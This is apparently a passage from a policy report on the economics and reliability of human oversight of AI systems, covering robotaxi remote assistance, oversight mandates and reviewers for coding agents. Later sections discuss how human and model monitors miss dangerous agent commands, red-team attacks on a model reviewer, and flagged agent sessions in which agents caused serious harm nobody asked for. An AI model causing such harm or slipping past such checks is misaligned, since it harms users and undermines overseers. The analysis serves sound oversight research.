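The security argument is that someone could bribe or coerce a worker abroad, or take over a whole centre, where American police would have no authority. Bot Auto also argues that supply chains need to be resilient. An overseas centre does add such risks, but Waymo says its spread of centres protects the service if one fails. The possible damage also depends on what the staff can do. Someone who breaks into a centre that can steer trucks could cause a crash, but if the centre can only suggest routes, they would also have to get past the truck's own checks.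 Limiting the staff's powers would reduce the danger from an American centre as well.

Few jobs are at stake in remote assistance. Waymo has about 35 agents on duty in the Philippines at any time, so replacing them would create roughly 150 full-time American jobs. Far more people drive taxis and trucks for a living, and software may further reduce the number of remote assistance jobs. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), from Congressman Vince Fong's office, presents the trucking provisions as an answer to a shortage of drivers, which he expects to exceed 160,000 by 2030.

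Bot Auto's promise to keep its assistants in the United States is weak evidence about how companies respond to higher costs, because its assistants were already there. The company also stands to gain from the contrast with Waymo. It calls domestic staffing a baseline for the whole industry, but its promise covers only where assistants work, so it could still give each one more trucks.

### Paid monitors in Minneapolis

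The most expensive proposal, an ordinance in Minneapolis, would have required every robotaxi to carry a licensed driver who earned at least the minimum wage and had immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reports that no other American city had proposed anything similar.

Supporters wanted to protect the jobs of thousands of rideshare drivers and also worried about safety and traffic. The rule would not have started until October 2027, which supporters said would give the city time to study the cars, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban". Mayor Jacob Frey agreed and argued that the state should regulate the cars instead.

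The council approved the ordinance on 1 October 2026, and Frey vetoed it (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On 15 October, an attempt to override the veto failed, with seven of the nine votes it needed. The ordinance's supporters plan to try again (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). Waymo was still testing in the city with people behind the wheel and had no paying passengers there.

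Waymo objected because of the expense, which can be estimated from its national figures for February, when each car gave about 19 rides a day. If a car is on the road for 16 hours a day and its monitor earns the city's minimum wage of about $16 an hour, the wage comes to $13.50 a ride. Adding 40% for benefits and management raises that to almost $19, which is close to Waymo's average San Francisco fare of $20 and over 30 times what it spends on remote assistance. The company would still have to pay for the car, the software and the remote team.

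At that price, a company would probably stay away from Minneapolis. Offshore wages don't matter for this job, because the monitor has to be in the car. Supporters who mainly want to protect drivers may count the absence of robotaxis as success. Keeping robotaxis out would protect passengers only if driverless cars were more dangerous than the human drivers they would replace. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars were involved in fewer crashes than cars with human drivers.

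Having someone in the car doesn't guarantee that they will pay attention either. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and was responsible for watching the road. The Minneapolis ordinance would have required a licence and a minimum wage for the job, but few people can stay alert for hours while doing it.

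### Rules that raise pay at the source

Labour law can also make oversight more expensive without mentioning AI. In June 2025 the International Labour Organization's annual conference decided to write a binding convention on platform work, and the final negotiations were due in June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and usually takes effect a year after the second ratification, so even if delegates adopted the text on schedule, it could not have raised pay by December 2026.

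Its effect on clients will depend on how countries treat unpaid time. Paying annotators for that time could raise labour costs per productive hour by 37%, according to the earlier estimate. If many countries ratified, it would be harder to avoid that increase by moving work. If Kenya ratified and its competitors didn't, a platform could offer the same tasks elsewhere the next day.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees and requires a person to make any decision to close a worker's account. But it applies only to work done in the EU. It may make an annotator in Portugal more expensive but not one in Egypt, which would widen the wage gap and make offshore annotation more attractive.

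Regional boards set minimum wages in the Philippines, but Congress has considered a larger national increase. In June 2025 the House passed a rise of 200 pesos a day, which is about $3.40, or 43 cents an hour. The Senate had already approved a 100-peso rise, but the congressional term ended before the chambers agreed on a figure. If Waymo paid an extra 43 cents for each hour of Philippine labour, its cost per ride would rise by less than a cent. The same increase would matter far more to a client buying simple labels from people who earn $1.59 an hour.

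A bill introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2024 would have made outsourcing firms, rather than their clients, responsible for workers' legal claims. Meta faces claims of about $770,000 per worker in one Kenyan case, so such a rule could reduce clients' expected cost of using Kenyan workers by much more than a wage rise would add. It would also remove one of the few ways moderators can hold the company that designs their work responsible for it. A government that wants outsourcing jobs has an incentive to pass such a rule despite that loss to workers.

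### Ben Green's objection

Deployers may weaken mandatory oversight to save money, but Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks such mandates are flawed even when deployers try to comply. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that they rely on people for oversight that evidence suggests they can't reliably provide.

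Some of the policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, so an agency can comply by adding a person who approves everything. Others let officials overrule the algorithm, but in experiments people often overrule good advice and follow bad advice. Policies that require "meaningful" human involvement usually rely on training or explanations to address these problems, which have a poor record of helping people spot a system's mistakes.

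Green is more concerned that a mandate makes a faulty system look acceptable. A city might refuse to let software assign risk scores to defendants, but agree once it hears that a judge will make the final decision. If the judge can't tell which scores are wrong, the city has adopted faulty software and can blame the judge for the software's mistakes. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

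If a review does nothing, lower wages only make it cheaper to claim that a person is in charge. A wage rise that ended such reviews would remove very little protection and might make it more obvious that the system was operating alone.

The best reply is that people's ability to check a machine varies greatly with the task. A judge may wait years to learn whether a defendant reoffends and never learn what would have happened under a different decision, but a remote assistant can usually see which lane the cones close. In the brand-safety test, human reviewers judged videos correctly more often than any of the models did. Green's evidence is most persuasive where the right answer is hidden or slow to emerge, and mandates are easier to defend where an overseer can see it at once.

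Defenders can add that even a weak mandate has legal value. The Amsterdam drivers won partly because the law gave them a right that Uber's symbolic review did not satisfy. Without that right, Uber could have admitted that software closed their accounts. A court can also begin its inquiry with a named overseer and a record of the decision. This is a good reason to keep a right to human review, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence that the review catches mistakes. A law could require both the review and the evidence.

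### Mandates without a quality standard

The table shows what each rule fixes. "Open" means that the deployer decides.

| Rule | Where a person is required | Amount of checking | Location | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems | Open, except two people for remote biometric matches | Open | Open |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Supervising complaint decisions | Open | Open | Open |
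| Data-protection law, Article 22 | Serious decisions, often only on request | Open, but courts can reject a symbolic review | Open | Open |
| BUILD America 250 Act, not passed | On board school buses and hazardous loads | Open, though limits on vehicles per person may follow | United States | Open |
| Minneapolis ordinance, vetoed | Every robotaxi | One monitor per car | In the car | At least the minimum wage |

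None of these rules sets a minimum share of mistakes that the overseer must catch. This matters most when wages rise. Suppose a law requires a person to confirm each of a million automated decisions a year, of which 10,000 are wrong. At $12.50 an hour, spending 40 seconds on each decision costs about $139,000. If the rate doubles to $25, the deployer can stay within the same budget by cutting the time to 20 seconds, and the records will still show a million human confirmations.

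Suppose reviewers catch 80% of mistakes in 40 seconds but only 50% in 20. The number they miss then rises from 2,000 to 5,000, even though the deployer complies with the law. If the law allowed selective review, the deployer could spend the same $139,000 on 40-second reviews of the riskiest half of decisions. If that half contained 90% of the mistakes, reviewing only those decisions would leave 2,800 mistakes uncaught. At the higher wage, the requirement to check every decision would therefore make the system less safe than selective review would.

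A quality standard would directly test how well overseers correct mistakes. An auditor could mix 200 decisions with known mistakes into the ordinary queue and measure how many the overseers correct. If they caught about 80%, the sample would estimate the true rate to within about six percentage points. The deployer could use workers in any country and give them as much time as they needed, but it could not offset a higher wage by halving that time if the catch rate then fell below the minimum. The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, and auditors would have to prevent staff from recognising them.

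Such a test would be hard to design for rare events like a child stepping in front of a robotaxi. It would be much easier for loan applications or appeals, where testers can draw on mistakes from past cases. European standards bodies could add a test to their unfinished standards for high-risk systems before the first duties for those systems take effect in December 2027.

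## How the demand for overseers grows as AI systems multiply

Even a law with a good quality standard would fail if deployers couldn't find enough people to meet it. The number of overseers needed depends on how fast deployment grows and how fast the share of output that people review falls. If a system's output doubles while that share halves, the number stays the same. Offshore wages affect what overseers cost, but don't directly affect how many are needed.

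### A worked example for software agents

A software agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running a command, editing a file or sending an email. Suppose a company's agents take 100 million actions a day, the company sends 1% of them to human reviewers, and each review takes a minute. The million reviews would take about 16,700 hours of work a day. If each person reviews for six hours per shift, the company needs about 2,800 reviewers every day.

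The table shows what happens as the agents multiply. It assumes that the company pays for eight hours to get six hours of reviewing.

| Actions a day | Share reviewed | Minutes per review | Reviewers each day | Annual cost at $4 an hour | At $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% | 1 | 2,800 | $32 million | $324 million |
| 10 billion | 1% | 1 | 278,000 | $3.2 billion | $32 billion |
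| 10 billion | 0.1% | 1 | 27,800 | $324 million | $3.2 billion |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 1 | 2,800 | $32 million | $324 million |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | 5 | 139,000 | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |

In the third row, actions have grown a hundredfold and the share reviewed has fallen tenfold, so the company needs ten times as many overseers. But the cost of oversight per action has fallen to a tenth, from 0.9 cents to 0.09 cents at the higher wage. A company that earns the same from each action could afford this oversight more easily, unless competition drives down its prices, as in the earlier example of cost disease.

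The estimate depends most on the share of cases people review, because a deployer can set it at almost any level. It also depends on the time per review, which may well rise. If a model handles the easy cases, people are left with the hard ones, and if those take five minutes each, the workforce grows fiftyfold instead of tenfold.

### How much review agents get now

Some of the best public data on real agents comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic used an AI model to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

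If the company in the example gave 73% of its actions a one-minute review, it would need about 203,000 reviewers. If it reviewed only the irreversible actions, it would need 2,200. Reviewing 1% of actions, as in the example, is therefore close to asking a person before every irreversible action.

Nearly half of the agents' actions were software engineering, where the person overseeing an agent is often the programmer who gave it the task. That programmer knows what the agent should be doing. Their review is never billed as oversight, and wages in Manila have little effect on it.

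Programmers also approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many problems the users missed.

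### Whether agents will need less help over time

Waymo's requests per mile have been falling, and the company expects the decline to continue, according to McNamara's letter. However, California's count of longer stops per mile was flat for two quarters. If Waymo drove ten times as many miles, requests per mile would have to fall by 90% for the total to stay the same.

Driving is a favourable case because a robotaxi does the same job on the same streets every day, it can usually stop when it is unsure, and its maker can learn from each answer a human agent gives. Motional told Senator Markey that paths its agents have reviewed can become training data that reduces the need for help.

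Open-ended work differs because people give better agents harder tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and users also interrupted it more on complex tasks. So an agent could improve and still need as much help per task as before.

Anthropic's staff intervened in Claude Code's work 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At that pace, interventions per session would halve every five and a half months. But the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different people and months, but the number of users seems to have grown several times faster than the need for help fell.

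### Limits other than price

The online workforce is large enough for simple reviews. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work online. The low figure comes from website data and leaves out China, and the high one comes from a survey in 17 countries. The survey also suggests that 132.5 million are "main" gig workers, who earn over a quarter of their income from at least 20 hours of gig work a week, or over half from 10 to 19 hours.

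The 278,000 reviewers in the table's second row would be about 0.2% of the world's 132.5 million main gig workers. If all 132.5 million spent six hours a day on one-minute reviews, they could do 48 billion a day. At a 1% review rate, that would cover about 4.8 trillion agent actions a day, or 4,800 for each of a billion users. In practice, shortages would appear well before that point, since many of these people have other work and only some speak the right language.

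Hiring could be a tighter limit. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports that the Philippines' contact-centre and business-process segment added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025. At that rate, hiring 278,000 reviewers would take more than four years.

Offshore wages are rising too slowly to matter much compared with the growth in AI systems. Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, reports forecasts from IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing association. In 2025 the industry earned about $21,000 per worker. The 2028 forecasts imply about $23,500 at both the low and high ends, a rise of 11% to 12% over three years. If hourly rates rose at the same pace, a $4 rate would take about 60 years to reach $40. Revenue per worker is only a rough guide to wages, but even if hourly rates rose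 10% a year, the increase would take 24 years.

Training new staff also takes time. Motional spends about 60 days preparing a remote assistant. If demand for reviewers doubles every three months, a company that starts training enough people for today's demand will have only 63% of the reviewers it needs when the training ends two months later. Cheap labour helps because the company can afford to train more people than it currently needs.

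Attention may be the most serious limit on routine approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Each session included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

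A reviewer who handles one request a minute reaches the fiftieth within the first hour. If the company in the example let each person review only 50 actions a day, it would need 20,000 people instead of 2,800. Low wages would make such short shifts more affordable, though the experiment didn't test whether rest restores attention. The testers were also busy coding in an artificial environment, so people whose only job is to review might do better.

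Remote-assistance companies have different rules about fatigue. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Interiano told Markey that Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks and a way to report fatigue without punishment. Neither company has published error rates for each hour of a shift, which would show how long people can do this work well.

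Asking overseers to make fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan may just reflect a difference in taste, but people evidently think more carefully about plans than about permission requests.

### Work that generalists can't judge

Offshore hiring saves the least when only a specialist can tell whether the AI is right. For easy work, a client can replace an American with a Filipino at a fraction of the wage. Specialists are scarcer and can often sell their skills abroad, so the savings tend to shrink. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a range of $243 to $1,948 a month for Philippine call-centre workers, against an American average of $2,866. The American figure is about 12 times the bottom of the Philippine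 range but only 1.5 times the top. The comparison is only suggestive because it sets a range against an average.

As with annotation, adding more generalists or giving them longer to review doesn't help if none of them can recognise the mistake. A two-month course isn't enough to train a generalist as an engineer.

AI also reduces the number of people whose wages a client can save on. The head of an Indian staffing firm, quoted by 凤凰网, says one person with AI can now do contract work that once took a legal department of 30. If those people cost $4 an hour in one country and $40 in another, moving 30 jobs saves $1,080 an hour and moving one saves $36. The remaining person must catch the model's mistakes in work that 30 people used to do, so the client has less reason to choose that person by price.

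### Offshore service jobs in 2026

Generalist reviewers would be easier to recruit if AI were putting call-centre staff out of work, but the evidence for 2026 is mixed. Rogelberg cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who notes that Philippine outsourcing employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled. Slok thinks AI makes each customer call cheaper, so companies pay for more of them. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

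Slok also cites falling unemployment in the Philippines and India since 2021, but that is weak evidence because both countries were then in the middle of the pandemic.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that headcount is 5.3% below its peak in December 2023 and has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Employment could still be growing in the Philippines if clients are moving work there from more expensive countries. In India, 凤凰网 reports, the top IT companies added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, compared with thousands a year earlier. Those companies mostly do software and back-office work, so their hiring is weak evidence about demand for moderators.

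Philippine growth is also slowing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that IBPAP once hoped for 2.5 million jobs by 2028 and now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. There were about 1.9 million in 2025, so the low end of that range would be a small decline. IBPAP expects employment to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and revenue by 5.3%. Punongbayan argues that the revised forecast partly corrects an unrealistic target, and that the effect of AI can't be isolated from industry totals. Clients may also be delaying expansion because of American proposals to bring call centres home.

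Some job losses don't appear in employment totals right away, because Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", without work but still formally employed, for up to six months. Ammachchi describes about 1,900 alleged cases at two companies. That is only 0.1% of the industry's workforce, though there may be many more cases.

Offshore service employment therefore seems to be growing slowly in the Philippines and shrinking in call centres worldwide. None of these counts separates people who oversee AI from people who answer customers. Ammachchi reports that clients increasingly pay vendors for results instead of hours. A vendor paid this way keeps the savings if it replaces a reviewer with a model, so low wages may do less to protect the reviewer's job.

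### Human verification as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to limit how much value an economy gets from AI. In their model, an agent takes over a task when it can do it for less than a person's wage. A person can afford to check the task when the check costs less than the deployer's budget for it. The difference between the two is the "measurability gap":

Δm = m_A − m_H

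Here m_A is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply enough, and m_H is the share that people can check cheaply enough. Suppose agents can do 80 tasks out of 100 and people can affordably check 50. The gap between the two shares is 30 percentage points. The two groups of tasks overlap by 30 to 50, which leaves 30 to 50 tasks that agents can do but people cannot affordably check. In the model, only checked work adds to useful output. Unchecked work looks productive but may not do what anyone wanted.

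Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to grow because computing capacity can expand quickly, while reviewers need years of experience and can work only so many hours a day. They also think automation will reduce the supply of experts. In the "missing junior loop", AI takes over the routine work that used to train beginners. In the "codifier's curse", experts who correct AI systems produce the data later used to replace them. An expert who refuses to do this gains little, since a rival can sell the same corrections.

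Early evidence fits the first of these. Punongbayan cites a Stanford study from August 2026, which found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mainly because of weaker hiring. The results are presented as descriptive, with no causal claim. For the Philippines, Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships in case automation removes the simple tasks that recruits learn from.

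The prediction that verification will be scarce relies mainly on the assumption that checking stays slow. Catalini and colleagues accept that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find, and that tamper-proof records of an agent's actions could make checking easier still. They also count any check a machine can perform, such as a software test, as ordinary production. Human verification is then scarce partly by definition, since it consists of whatever machines can't yet check. Their model includes no estimate of how much that leaves, which is what matters in practice.

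### Model reviewers with human spot checks

The main alternative is to have models check every action and people check a sample. Anthropic's experiment supports the model checks. Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, while a model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands and didn't get worse in long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the model reviewer. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

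Anthropic has since made the model reviewer the default for many customers and stopped charging most of them for it. The system returns to manual approval if the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In this case oversight moved directly from the user to a model, and a vendor's staff never did the work. The user's checks had cost Anthropic nothing, so hiring reviewers even at $4 an hour would not have saved it money.

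Catalini and colleagues warn that measured safety may improve while hidden errors grow, because models can share blind spots. The experiment can't test this directly, but it shows that people and the model tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught 15% of the commands the model blocked and only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total caught from 89% to just 89.6%. A person as inattentive as the testers is therefore a poor backup for the model.

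Specialists looking for weaknesses were more useful. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the model reviewer with artificial examples. After Anthropic made changes, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. This kind of oversight needs a small, skilled team, whose wages would add very little to the cost of each action.

Random checks also need surprisingly few people. If a share p of actions are wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a deployer needs

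n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that gives 2,995 checks. The number is almost the same whether agents take 100 million actions a day or 10 billion. At a minute each, the checks take 50 hours and cost $200 at $4 an hour or $2,000 at $40, so a large company could easily afford the higher wage.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. The next table relaxes that assumption and counts only reviewing time.

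| Error rate | Share of errors the reviewer recognises | Checks needed | Cost at $4 an hour | At $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 2,995 | $200 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 22,000 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | No number is enough | | |
| 1 in a million | All | 3 million | $200,000 | $2 million |

Reviewers' wages matter more when errors are rare, especially if the deployer repeats the test after every model update and for each kind of task. But cheap labour doesn't help when reviewers can't recognise the errors. The prediction that spot checks will suffice therefore depends on having reviewers who can see what went wrong, and Catalini and colleagues expect such experts to be scarce.

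A system can also do a great deal of harm even if a sample of its actions contains no errors. If 2,995 checks find no errors, the deployer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. But at 10 billion actions a day, a rate just under that would produce nearly 10 million errors daily. As in content moderation, sampling would leave almost all of them uncorrected.

Reviewing a sample of actions cannot undo an irreversible one, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If 0.8% of 10 billion daily actions were irreversible and a person spent a minute approving each, the work would take about 222,000 reviewers. It would cost $2.6 billion a year at $4 an hour, or $26 billion at $40. A company might offer this protection only at offshore wages, but even then it would be poor value if the reviewers caught only one dangerous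 action in seven.
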